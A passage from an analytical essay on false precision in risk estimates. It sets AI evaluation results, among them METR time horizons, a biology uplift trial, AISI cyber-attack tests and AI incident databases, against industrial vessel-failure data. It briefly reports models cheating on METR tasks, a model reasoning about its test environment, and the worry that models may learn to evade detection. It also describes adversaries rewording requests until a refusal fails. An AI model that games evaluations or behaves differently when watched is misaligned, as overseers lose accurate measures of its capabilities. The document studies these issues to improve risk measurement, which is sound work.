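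The intervals do not include this uncertainty, because each assumes a single scoring rule. Someone who saw only the first row would think a horizon above 40 hours unlikely. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and says that the wording of the prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR still had to use expert judgement to decide whether the model was dangerous. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores shared by OpenAI, the company under assessment, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems. METR is much more open about this judgement than the COVO analysts were about theirs. It discloses that OpenAI had to approve the post and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

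Time horizons can be very uncertain even when cheating is not the main problem. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results did little to set an upper limit on the estimate. Similarly, a vessel record without ruptures does not set a lower limit on the failure rate.

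The obvious remedy is to use harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, includes results on much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The staff may well be right, but no program can check such designs automatically. As tasks become more like real research, the measurement depends more on the scorers' opinions.

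### The 1.4 from a biology trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on how much language models help beginners with laboratory work. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one that could use only the internet and one that could also use the leading language models. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using harmless materials. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

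Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). Because nine successes are too few to say much about the difference, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they added after the planned ones. The table gives the ratio of the success rate with language models to the rate without them.

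| What the ratio describes | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, from the counts | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Core tasks, from the later model | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| A typical single task, from the later model | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

A risk modeller who uses only the 1.4 as a measured value of uplift would leave out the interval and the roughly 15% chance, according to the same statistical model, that language models make no difference or make things worse. The modeller would also leave out the planned comparison, which found a slight difference in the opposite direction.

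The uplift of 1.4 also applies to only one task. A modeller who splits the work into three steps and multiplies each by 1.42 gets a combined uplift of 2.9, more than twice the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimate for the three core tasks together. This is probably partly because the same able people tend to succeed at several tasks, so the steps are not independent.

A ratio is also useless without the rate it multiplies. Multiplying the trial's rate of 6.6% by 1.4 gives 9%. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% would succeed with the internet only, and multiplying that figure by 1.4 gives 17%. Neither result is the chance of making a dangerous virus, because the trial left out acquiring the materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

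The trial had so few successes that it had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if language models had doubled the odds of success, so it would be just as wrong to report that AI does not help. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average.

The forecasters had expected 27% of the group with language models to complete the core tasks. Four of the 77 did, which gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 13%, so the trial showed within months that this forecast was much too high. Nobody has been able to correct the vessel rate so quickly. But the forecasts also implied an uplift of 2.25 (27 ÷ 12), which is inside the interval for uplift calculated from the counts. The trial therefore did not refute the predicted uplift, which is the quantity that models like SaferAI's use.

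The participants used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available partway through. Companies have since replaced these with more capable systems, and users have had more practice. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. A modeller could reasonably raise the 1.4 to allow for newer systems, but nobody has measured how large the increase should be. The COVO analysts had the same problem when they adjusted old boiler surveys for modern tanks.

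### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The attack would take people an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

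If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of k successes in ten follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = [10! ÷ (k! × (10 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

The lower end of the 95% interval is the p at which three or more successes would have only a 2.5% chance:

1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.07

The upper end is the p at which three or fewer would have a 2.5% chance:

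P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.65

The interval therefore runs from about 7% to 65%. A risk model that used 30% as a known value would leave out a nearly tenfold uncertainty.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a later test in which a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for its success rate is 26 to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the earlier version's. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. The newer version also completed a second network that the earlier one had not, so AISI is probably right that it is stronger. Anyone who quotes a success rate for Mythos Preview has to specify the version.

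None of these intervals applies to an attack on a real company. AISI gave the model access to the network, which had no active defenders, and did not penalise it for setting off alarms. It also stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and expects that a higher limit would have improved the results. Suppose a modeller judges that real defences would reduce the success rate by a factor of between 2 and 20. Dividing the interval of 7 to 65% by this factor gives a range of 0.3 to 33%, and the modeller's judgement adds as much uncertainty to that range as having only ten attempts does.

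Some judgement enters even before testing starts. AISI also calculates time horizons for hacking, using a larger set of short tasks. It timed human experts on just over a third of these and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It limits the model to 2.5 million tokens per task, because without a limit the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. AISI explains that the limit makes models comparable over time but understates what they can do. The limit is sensible for following a trend but poor for a risk model, which should account for what an attacker with more money could achieve.

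### Incident records without a denominator

Tests of an AI model's abilities do not measure how often it harms people, so a modeller needs records of incidents to estimate that frequency. Epoch AI notes that sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched that model on a range of hacking tests and was released without catastrophe.

The AI Incident Database collects reports of AI incidents, mostly from the media. Its founder, McGregor (2026), writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the idea came from aviation and nuclear power, which systematically collect records of their failures. Booth (2026) writes in TIME that reports in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024.

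This is a numerator. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that such counts mix three things, which one can write as a product:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harm recorded

If AI use doubled in a year and the share of incidents recorded stayed the same, a 50% rise in recorded incidents would mean that harm per use had fallen by a quarter. If use rose by only 20%, harm per use would have risen by a quarter. The count could also rise by half with no change in use or harm if journalists became 50% more likely to report an incident.

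Exposure data are available for a few kinds of AI. Tech Policy Press gives the example of automated vehicles, for which regulators can calculate crashes per million miles and compare companies. For deepfakes (faked images, video or sound), there is no agreement on whether to count the files made, the people who see them or the situations in which they could do harm. Ranking companies by number of incidents also leaves out exposure. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company in its sample of firms registered with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet. This could be because OpenAI's products are unusually dangerous or because people use them a great deal.

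The definition of an incident can change the numerator more than any trend does. Mengesha and colleagues counted conversations in which AI systems encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. It had 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. Six of the 12 were about individuals, and the others were safety tests and reports that combined many cases, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users. The harm recorded in 2025 was therefore 6 times that of 2024 when measured in entries, but at least 5,000 times when measured in cases.

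Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute numbers because a constant bias cancels out in year-to-year comparisons. The principle is good, but the biases may not stay constant. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, predicts that underreporting will grow as AI becomes routine and single incidents attract less coverage. It also notes that the number of accounts a company bans reflects how much it invests in detection. A company that hired more investigators would therefore appear to have more misuse.

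Some kinds of harm rarely reach the record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependency seldom produce a single event that anyone would report. The totals for past years also continue to change, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, and McGregor writes that the database is still refining its criteria after eight years.

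Companies could supply much of the missing data, since they know how often people use their systems. McGregor explains that they rarely publish records of harm because a frank account of what went wrong could become evidence in a lawsuit. Reporting laws do not yet solve this. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union's rules do not require authorities to combine or publish the reports, and the Californian law covers only the most serious events at a few developers. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends that companies log failures caught before they did harm and give researchers access to audit data, which would bring AI records closer to those of British offshore operators.

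Mengesha and colleagues would give no estimate where the evidence is too thin, which by their rule means that the experts' plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. COVO's range for the vessel rate spans a factor of 73, just within that limit. The ASSURANCE teams' estimates for the truck unloading arm differed by a factor of 14,000, which exceeds it. METR's interval of 13 to 11,400 hours would also exceed it if one applied the same rule there. The threshold is a round number chosen by judgement, but a handbook with such a rule would have had some empty cells, and readers are less likely to mistake an empty cell for knowledge.

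### Steel tanks and software

Plant and AI data share the problems of definition, exposure and reference class, but AI results go out of date faster. A storage tank built to a design code changes little over decades, so an analyst can add up its years of service and still learn something from a survey published in 1981. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold in a year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth in a year. A year of incident records therefore pools systems of very different ability, and adding more years does not bring the estimate closer to the rate for the newest system.

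Engineers can also check a vessel's failure rate against physics, as they did with the fracture model for LPG tanks. No comparable calculation uses a language model's design to predict how often it will help someone do harm.

A clean test record is also weaker evidence of safety for an AI system than for a tank. An inspector's presence doesn't affect whether a tank holds in a proof test, but METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about METR's test environment. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

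Unlike corrosion in a chemical plant, people who misuse an AI system adapt, looking for requests that it fails to refuse. If a system wrongly complies with one harmful request in 1,000, and each new wording is an independent try, someone who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of success. The average of 0.1% would therefore badly understate the danger. Defenders adapt too, so a success rate measured before they repair a weakness may be far too high afterwards. Because both sides adapt, there is no constant rate that more data could reveal.

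Failures of AI systems are also less independent than those of vessels. Millions of people may use the same version of a model, so one flaw can affect all of them on the same day. A Poisson interval would be much too narrow for such a record. But a company can correct the flaw everywhere at once, whereas badly designed tanks have to be repaired one by one.

These differences mostly make false precision worse for AI, but researchers can collect data by testing an AI system far more easily than by waiting for vessels to fail. If AISI ran its simulated attack 100 times and the model succeeded in 30, the 95% interval for its success rate would narrow from 7–65% to 21–40%. AISI could also repeat the test with active defenders, which it plans to add, and replace part of the judged factor for real defences with a measured one. Researchers can also randomise who receives help from AI, as Hong and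 colleagues did, to separate its effect from other influences on success.

Repetition can also establish low rates. A company could put 3 million short requests to a model far more easily than anyone could collect 3 million vessel-years of data. If it found no failures, the 95% upper bound would be one failure per million requests. That is a strong test result if the requests resemble those that real users make, but the same bound would still allow 1,000 failures a day in a system that answers a billion requests a day.
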